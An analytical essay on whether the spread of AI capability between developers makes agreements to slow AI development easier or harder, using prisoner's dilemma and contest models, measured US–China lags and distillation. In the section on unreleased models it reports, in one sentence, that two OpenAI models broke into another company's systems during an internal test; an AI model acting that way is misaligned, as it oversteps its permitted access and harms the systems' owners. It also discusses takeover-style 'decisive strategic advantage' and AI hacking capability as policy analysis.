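# Whether the spread of AI capability makes cooperation on AI easier or harder

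## The two arguments about diffusion and cooperation

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the developer that first had it to others. It happens through published research, copying of rivals' products, staff changing employers, and theft. In the summer of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies began publicly calling for slower development. Whether rivals can agree to slow down depends partly on how many there are and how far apart their capabilities are, and diffusion changes both.

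Some people argue that the fast spread of AI capability makes cooperation easier, because nobody will compete very hard for a lead they can't keep. Others argue that it makes cooperation harder, because evenly matched rivals have a strong reason to race, and each newcomer is another party that might cheat on an agreement and that others have to monitor.

(Readers of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Good Authority discussed with him in an interview, will know "diffusion" in another sense, the uptake of a technology across a country's economy. Capability diffusion is movement between developers.)

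### Who races, and what cooperation would be

A frontier developer is a firm or state programme able to build systems close to the most capable in existence. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind as the American frontier developers. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which are some months behind on most estimates. The parties to a race can be firms or governments. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

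Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than the parties would jointly choose. Two firms that would jointly choose their present speed are not racing, however fast they go.

The prize in this race is whatever a party gains by arriving first rather than later. For companies, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists patents and trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and researchers. For states, the prize is power. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

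Askell and colleagues define cooperation narrowly. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safe development, even if it competes on everything else. Companies could cooperate through shared safety rules, pacing (deliberately developing AI more slowly than they could), or limits that outsiders check.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes a mixture of these in three steps. First, a team of outside evaluators gets ongoing access to an AI company, much like an employee's, verifies that the company follows its safety practices, and reports incidents. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has committed to this step whether or not others do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, and hardest, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian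 ones. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. A party defects if it breaks an agreement of any form, openly or in secret.

### Catch-up and entry

Catch-up happens when a developer that is behind learns the leader's methods and draws level. If there are two developers and one is a year ahead, catch-up eliminates that lead, but there are still two developers.

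Now suppose the same methods leak further, and six other companies use them to build comparable systems. This entry increases the number of frontier developers from two to eight, but doesn't change the original two's positions relative to each other. The number of pairs of developers who might distrust each other rises from one to twenty-eight.

Catch-up and entry often have the same cause. When a company releases a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it, the nearest rival gets a little closer and new companies get a start. According to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV, ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026. That count alone doesn't show how many of the ten are near the frontier or whether the best of them gained on American companies. Catch-up can also happen without entry, for example if one government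 steals a model and keeps it to itself.

Much of the dispute about diffusion comes from treating catch-up and entry as one thing. The hopeful argument is mostly about catch-up, while three of the four standard objections to it are about entry. Someone could consistently accept the hopeful argument for two equally capable developers and reject it for eight.

### The prisoner's dilemma and free-riding

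The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation for why anyone would race if everyone would prefer not to. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to the AI companies, which may all be safer if all slow down, though any company that slows down alone risks defeat. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes the same problem, saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Here is the game with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better and developer A's payoff comes first.

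| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So even if neither is reckless or mistaken, both race and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by pacing.

Askell and colleagues put the choice as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B pacing. Write *a* for A's payoff when both pace, *b* when A paces alone, *c* when A races alone, and *d* when both race. A paces if

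*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

With the numbers in the table this comes to 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which no probability satisfies, so A races however much it trusts the other player. But suppose the prize shrinks, so that racing alone brings 2.5 instead of 5, and being left behind leaves A with 0.5 instead of 0. Then A paces whenever *p* is above one half. The game has changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which the best reply to pacing is pacing and the players only need enough confidence in each other. A hopeful view of diffusion assumes that it shifts the real payoffs in this direction.

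The table leaves out a lot, as Askell and colleagues say of their own version. Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can punish a defector later, which makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round. Cooperation also comes in degrees, and it may be unclear whether a company has kept its word.

Free-riding is a related problem that arises with many players. A free-rider enjoys a benefit that others provide without contributing to it. Restraint in AI invites free-riding because the benefits of deployment are often private while the risks fall on everybody, as Stafford and Trager (2022) observe of new technologies in general in *The IAEA Solution*. Suppose each developer gives up 4 by holding back, and its restraint produces safety worth 6, spread evenly over all developers. If everyone holds back, each is 2 better off, whether there are two developers or eight. With two,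 a developer that quietly drops out saves 4 and loses its half of the safety it was producing, which is 3, so it gains 1. With eight, it loses only an eighth of 6, so it gains 3.25, more than three times as much.

The free-riding just described, in which one party takes advantage of another's restraint, threatens an agreement. It is easy to confuse with a second kind, free-riding on another's research, which is one of the ways diffusion happens. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers to a market can benefit from the front-runner's research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream and spend less energy to keep the same pace.

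### The hopeful argument

The case for thinking that diffusion helps cooperation has four premises.

1. Diffusion stops anyone from gaining a decisive lead.
2. Without a decisive lead, the prize for being first is smaller.
3. With a smaller prize, parties race less.
4. Parties that race less find agreements easier to make and keep.

A lead is decisive if its holder can turn it into lasting dominance before rivals catch up. If rivals reliably catch up within months, the leader may gain a few months of extra revenue or a short-lived military edge, but it can't lock anyone out. This covers premises 1 and 2 of the argument, which are about the technology and its markets.

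Premises 3 and 4 concern behaviour. Askell and colleagues give the reason for premise 3, that a smaller prize means less racing. If moving first brings little or no advantage, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut safety work to achieve it. Askell and colleagues raise this as a possibility, then spend the paper on the more pessimistic case in which the advantage is at least moderate. The reason for premise 4, that less racing makes agreements easier, is already in the payoff table. A party that would gain little by cheating, and lose little if another party cheated, can sign an agreement with fairly modest trust.

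A recent statement of much of this comes from two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. They write against American officials who justify light regulation by the need to beat China, among them Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whom they quote as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the business of getting AI systems to act in line with human goals.)

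Arbel and Tokson assert premise 1 outright. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its rivals too. A lasting military victory would require disabling the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They doubt that anyone can keep an economic lead either, since users increasingly treat models as interchangeable. They consider the main route to a runaway lead, an AI system that improves itself, but argue that it would need exponential returns, which they don't expect. They also assert premise 2 outright, saying that the benefits of winning are "far smaller and more temporary" than believers in the race suppose. They still think an American lead is worth having, much as a lead in any other global industry is.

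Arbel and Tokson address premise 3 less directly. They argue that racing isn't worth the harm it could cause, up to war and human extinction, and that talk of a race helps to create one, because each side reads the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. This seems to imply that governments would race less if they stopped thinking of AI as a race. But they are advising governments and explaining where some of the racing comes from, and they leave implicit the prediction in premise 3 about what rivals will do once the prize is small.

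Premise 4 is even less explicit. It appears in a closing list of policies that they think become conceivable once the race metaphor is gone, including shared safety standards, measured pacing, and international agreements on military AI. Such policies could still be very hard to agree on or enforce.

### Four objections

1. *Level rivals race harder.* This is an objection to premise 3, and it comes from catch-up. What a developer gains by a sprint is roughly the size of the prize multiplied by how much the sprint improves its chance of winning. The hopeful argument is about the size of the prize. But between level rivals a small burst of speed can decide who comes first, so the other factor may grow while the prize shrinks. Askell and colleagues, who supply the reasoning behind premise 3, also think that close front-runners make the problem worse, because each has more to gain from defecting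 and so has more reason to expect it of the other. Some people in government talk this way. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes furthest. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, and it puts the prospects for productive talks with China at their best when the American lead is large. This is close to the reverse of the hopeful argument, from a company that competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back. Oddly enough, Anthropic agrees with Arbel and Tokson that there is no finish line.

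2. *More racers speed up the race.* This too is an objection to premise 3, but it comes from entry. A developer thinking of slowing down has to ask whether any of its rivals will pass it, and seven rivals are more worrying than one. There is also a plainer effect that needs no change in anybody's behaviour. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of reaching some dangerous capability this year, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two developers and about 57% with eight.

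3. *More parties make defection likelier.* Here the target is premise 4, and entry is again the cause. The free-riding example gives one reason. Another is that developers differ in how dangerous they believe their systems to be. Askell and colleagues point out that a company which sees little risk sees little cost in defecting, and that its more cautious rivals, knowing this, trust it less. The more developers there are, the better the odds that at least one of them is like that.

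4. *More parties cost more to verify.* Verification is checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, and an agreement that nobody can check may not satisfy premise 4 at all. Amodei's scheme needs a team of evaluators inside every frontier company. Eight companies need eight teams, some of them perhaps in countries whose governments won't let them in, and somebody must also look out for a ninth developer that never signed.

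The four objections don't challenge premises 1 and 2, but other critics do. Anthropic believes the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. If that is right, the speed of diffusion depends partly on policy and can't be taken for granted in premise 1.

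## Whether diffusion rules out a decisive lead

The hopeful argument begins with the claim that diffusion stops anyone from gaining a decisive lead. Whether a lead is decisive depends on both its length and how long the leading country would need to turn it into dominance, so the claim can't be settled only by working out how many months China is behind the United States, which is what people often argue over. A four-month lead is more than enough for a country that would need a week, but worth little to one that would need ten years.

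The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a given follower reaching it. The conversion time is how long the leader needs, after reaching the capability, to turn it into a position that rivals can't undo by catching up. A lead is decisive if the conversion time is shorter than the lag.

Diffusion affects how far followers lag behind the leader, which several groups have measured. Nobody has measured the conversion time, which is how long a leader needs to turn its lead into dominance, because nobody has yet done this with AI. The conversion time depends partly on how well a follower can resist while it is still behind. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, since many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and are hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. If they are right, China could be years behind in AI and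 still prevent its own defeat. A company with a worse product has no such protection, though its rival still has to keep the customers it wins.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked when one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough to take control of the world. His answer depends on the length of the takeoff, which is the time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project to begin will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will be under way at once and probably none will get far ahead. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for a takeoff of months or a few years. He found that in earlier technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the runner-up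 was typically a few months to a few years behind.

Bostrom also saw that imitation slows the growth of a leader's advantage, and that a leader can resist imitation by keeping its work secret. But he was writing years before companies sold the public access to their best models, which has given imitators much more to learn from.

### How capabilities spread

Publication is the most familiar channel. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Open weights give away more than a paper does, because the recipient gets a finished model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on top of Meta's Llama. Leaders copy followers too, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Arbel and Tokson give both examples.

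Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade its own model's work. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

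Anthropic is making these accusations against its competitors, and it uses them to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Its claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation is harder to check than the number of accounts. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that distillation probably lets developers reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, though it describes the evidence as patchy. MiniMax may have gotten about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, and 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into other models. But smaller models gain less from distillation. R1 solved 79.8% of a set of competition maths problems, while a larger distilled model solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%. Distillation also seems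 unable to replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

Staff carry know-how when they change jobs. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and the founder of Moonshot studied at Carnegie Mellon before returning to China. However, Epoch AI points out that staff also move to the leading companies, which pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

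Theft could be the fastest way for AI capability to spread, since a thief who takes a model's weights can skip the training. Arbel and Tokson report at least one known breach of a major AI company in which someone stole proprietary data, and they consider AI companies easier to steal from than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

Falling costs spread capability more slowly but to more people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting its research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Falling costs probably help newcomers enter the field more than they help rivals catch up, because the leader's costs are falling too.

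Finally, a leader's success shows rivals that an approach works and is worth funding, even if the leader doesn't explain how it was done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months.

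The o1 story, the favourite example of people who believe in fast diffusion, slightly overstates how fast capability spreads. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up. On the same benchmark, it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4.

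Training time also limits how quickly a follower can copy the leader. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. A follower can avoid that wait by stealing the leader's weights, or by downloading them if the leader releases them.

### Measured lags

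The lag between AI developers depends on which developers and skills are compared and what counts as catching up, and the estimates differ on all three.

Epoch AI compares the best open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier study with data from January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months. But the test is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of these reruns. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six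 months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In the most recent estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index. The two groups used different tests, so this estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

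CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated the gap between the United States and China by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them unpublished, in five fields. It fitted a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, as examiners do with students and questions. By this estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. For example, it scored 97% on a public set of maths problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but 44% on a software test that CAISI had kept private, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

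| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

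Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 briefly made all these numbers look out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the American models K3 seemed to equal were 7 to 49 days old, and doubted that the benchmarks measured the right thing.

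A week after the release, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their choice in an average of 20, and K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make some sense, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against this kind of work, so a rival couldn't get the answers it would need to train on.

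Public benchmarks seem to understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The best Chinese and open-weight models, two groups that largely overlap, are probably four to eight months behind the leading models.

Even that range describes only past lags. A follower that matches a model from four months ago won't necessarily match today's best model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another composite index, equal to a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. A decisive lead depends on how long the follower takes to get from 51 to 60, which nobody can measure until it has happened. AISI gives the same warning about its own result, because in April 2026 two closed models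 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

The lag between leading American companies is shorter than the lag between the United States and China. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were within about three points of each other, with overlapping error ranges. For premise 1, this means that an American company hoping to dominate the industry would have far less time to do so than the United States would have to dominate China.

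### How much a four-month lag is worth

Researchers often measure an AI system by the length of task it can do, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For software engineering, scaling01 puts the doubling time at about four months. If the lag is also four months, the leader can do tasks twice as long as the follower can. In general the ratio is

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, tested AI models on 291 hacking tasks. The length of the tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months, or one doubling, behind the leading models. The leading models could complete tasks of roughly three hours, so the best open models should have been able to complete tasks of about an hour and a half.

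It's hard to see how anyone could dominate the software market, let alone the world, with a task length of three hours against a rival's one and a half. But the same study shows that a developer can easily get a bigger advantage by letting the same model work for longer. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals ten months of progress at the measured rate.

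However, a developer that is only moderately behind on average can still lack a critical capability entirely. Kimi K3 was moderately behind on most measures, but it did not manage to run code of its choice on someone else's machine in any of the 41 tasks. An attacker either achieves this or doesn't. If dominance depended on one such all-or-nothing capability, a factor of two in average task length could determine who had it. The leader would still have to finish using the capability before the follower acquired it.

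Now suppose that progress speeds up and the lag stays the same.

| Task length doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |
| 2 weeks (half a month) | 256 times | about 65,000 times |

This has already happened to a small degree. Since 2019, the doubling time in the Lyptus data has been 9.8 months. At that rate, a lag of 5.7 months would have given the leader an advantage of about 1.5 times instead of 2. So the gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months, which people cite as evidence that followers are keeping up, stays the same.

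Followers could use better AI to copy faster, in which case the lag would shrink too and the ratio might not change. But some of the lag comes from the time it takes to obtain chips and complete a training run, and better ideas only shorten that a little. The research part of the conversion time would probably get shorter as well, while the parts that involve factories, soldiers or persuading customers to switch might hardly change. Diffusion gives much less protection when AI progress is fast and the leader can get what it wants mainly through research.

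### Unreleased models

All of these measurements use models that outsiders can test. If the leader keeps its best model to itself, its true lead is longer than the measured one:

true lag = measured lag + time the leader holds its models back − time the follower holds its models back

If a leader uses its models internally for three months before release and a follower waits only one month, a measured lag of four months means a true lag of six. These holding times are hypothetical, but Epoch AI says its own four-month estimate may be too low partly because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was more capable.

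Companies also restrict who can use a model. ORF Middle East says that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking. One of the April jumps came from such a model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places it about seven months ahead of the trend, so a follower that had been four months behind and stayed on the old trend would have needed about eleven months to reach it.

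Holding a model back also makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't distil a model that they can't query. On the other hand, a company that sells nothing earns nothing, and frontier development is expensive. Its staff can still leave and spies can still get in. A company that announces a restricted model also tells its rivals what is possible, which was the most useful thing they learned from o1. A leader would have to hide even the existence of its best system to close that channel. (How long a party to an agreement could hide such a breakout is a matter of verification.)

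### AI that speeds up AI research

I think the most serious objection to premise 1 does not appear in any table of lags.

The leader's AI might become good enough at AI research to speed up the leader's progress and turn a short lead into a long one.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. The leader then builds a system that triples the speed of research. During the four months before the follower has an equivalent system, the leader gets three doublings instead of one, so its advantage in task length grows from a factor of two to a factor of eight. After that, the follower's research also runs at triple speed, so it remains four months and a factor of eight behind.

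Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that self-improvement would bring exponential returns, are more optimistic about followers. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and think that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit everyone. If the leader runs into such a limit, followers will close the gap. But exponential growth alone doesn't widen the lead. Task length already grows exponentially, and with a fixed lag the leader's advantage stays constant. The advantage grows when the doubling time shortens, as in the example, and a single burst of acceleration might be enough for a decisive lead if the leader can use its advantage within those four months.

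The example also assumes that the follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, but it may well fall further behind. Epoch AI notes that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research. In April 2026 it judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and it expected that to change within a few years. In that case the lag would grow while the conversion time shrank, and premise 1 could fail even though diffusion had worked well until then.

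### Computing power and other slow-moving leads

Know-how spreads much more easily than chips do. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can make up for some of that gap with more efficient methods, but only if the leader doesn't benefit from them equally. If a new method halves the cost of training for both, a leader with ten times the budget can still afford ten times as much training.

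*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets those who already have a lot of computing power reach higher levels. Cheaper training can therefore let many newcomers match last year's best models while the same few companies discover each new capability first. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" for much the same reason, since the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

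Distillation is an exception, because it helps followers far more than leaders. If it cut the computing power a follower needed by a factor of five, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a twofold one. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

A developer with ten times the chips would have an advantage over another with an identical model. It could run ten times as many copies, or let each copy work for longer, which made a large difference in the Lyptus study. Cheaper models partly offset this advantage for followers. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

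The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mostly sets these differences aside in *China has all but caught up*. He argues that language models give no company a lasting technical advantage, that the United States and China will therefore converge on a tie, and that price wars will eat the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. He called Kimi K3 "largely on a par" with the best American models a few days after its release. The hacking results suggest that this was too strong, but his argument about profits doesn't depend on exact parity. If a free model is good enough for most customers, the leader will struggle to turn a better one into lasting control of the market. This point about conversion time holds up better than his claim about the lag.

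In some technologies, the leader has stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, and contrast them with AI, where advances spread through papers, products and people changing jobs. They're probably right that AI methods spread this way. But frontier AI runs on advanced chips, so a country that controls the chip supply has an advantage that erodes more slowly than a lead in methods. Arbel and Tokson partly concede this, saying that much of the American lead before o1 rested on chips, data and capital.

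Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It is much less sure about later years, since China could smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to make enough of its own. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. A three-year lead in computing power gives its holder nine times as long to gain a decisive advantage as a four-month lead in models does. Whether three years would be enough depends on what the holder can do with the extra chips against a rival that has nearly the same models and, if the rival is a state, nuclear weapons.

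## How a smaller prize changes the incentive to race

Even if followers catch up before a leader can turn its lead into dominance, the hopeful argument still needs premises 2 and 3, that arriving first is worth less and that developers race less as a result. Calling the AI race "winner-take-all" conflates two quantities that diffusion can push in opposite directions. These are the size of the prize and contest sensitivity, which is how strongly a small head start raises the chance of winning. A lottery for a fortune has a big prize but low sensitivity, because one more ticket hardly changes the odds. Sensitivity is high in a close sprint, even for a small prize, because a slight lead can decide the winner.

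### A simple contest

The standard economic model of a contest has two parties, A and B, who spend effort *x* and *y* to win a prize *V*. A's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so its expected profit is

*V·x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

A keeps adding effort until the last unit adds one unit of expected winnings, which happens when *V·y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1. If the two parties are identical, *x* = *y*, so the condition becomes *V* / 4*x* = 1 and each side's effort equals a quarter of the prize. With a prize of 100, each puts in 25, wins half the time and makes an average profit of 25. If both had put in 1, they would have had the same odds and an average profit of 49 each. If the prize is halved to 50, each puts in 12.5. Premise 3 is therefore true in this model, where effort falls in proportion to the prize.

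Raising both efforts to a power *r* before calculating the shares adds sensitivity to the model. Each side then spends *rV* / 4 when *r* is at most 2. Above that, the parties no longer settle on a fixed level of effort. If diffusion halves the prize from 100 to 50 but doubles *r* from 1 to 2, each side still spends 25.

The model also clarifies premise 2. If the winner ends up with *W* and the loser with *L*, the prize that drives effort is *W* − *L*. So the prize can shrink a lot even if the winner does nearly as well as before. Suppose the winner used to get 100 and the loser nothing, and after diffusion they get 90 and 60. The prize falls from 100 to 30, and each side's effort falls from 25 to 7.5.

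### Racing by cutting safety work

In the simple contest, competitors race only by spending money. AI developers can also race by skipping safety work, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models that choice.

Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Each has a research capability that is fixed during the race, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the state with the better performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

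A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins and the technology works. Emery-Xu and colleagues call *η* "enmity". It represents the prize here because it is what a state loses by coming second.

Their name for contest sensitivity is decisiveness, *m*. If the two states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

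e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

When decisiveness, *m*, is 0, each developer has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and over 99% when *m* is 50. Decisiveness is low when researchers are searching through many ideas without knowing which will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one and everyone knows what it takes to build it. Diffusion may well raise *m*, because every developer learns which methods work and luck matters less.

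The model supports what premise 3 says about the prize. A higher *η* usually makes the states less safe and never makes them safer, whatever they know about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a next-generation fighter jet, where even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners because they lose little by coming second.

Higher decisiveness makes the race more dangerous under most conditions. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both states know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.45 and an *η* of 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If *η* falls to 0.45 and the gap stays the same, the leader chooses to be perfectly safe. But catch-up also narrows the gap. If it halves both the gap and the prize, the chance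 of disaster is again one half.

### What rivals know about each other

Diffusion also affects what developers know about their rivals. A developer that publishes its research or releases its weights shows everyone roughly how capable it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. The first situation is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

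Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that turn out to be close together cut safety sharply. When decisiveness is low, the calming effect is stronger, because the race depends heavily on luck and even close rivals gain little from cutting corners. Keeping capabilities private is worse in that case, because a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is, takes risks just in case, and sometimes wins by luck. When decisiveness is high, making capabilities public is worse. In one simulation, with an *η* of 0.9, the switch comes at an *m* of about 6.

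Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Openness about capabilities should make the race safer if developers still don't know which ideas will lead to the most powerful systems. But if they only need to apply a known method with more chips, openness could lead them to rush.

### Losers with dangerous systems

So far, the risk has depended only on the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's choices contribute to the risk, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Overall safety is then a weighted average, with *γ* on the winner's safety and 1 − *γ* on the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases.

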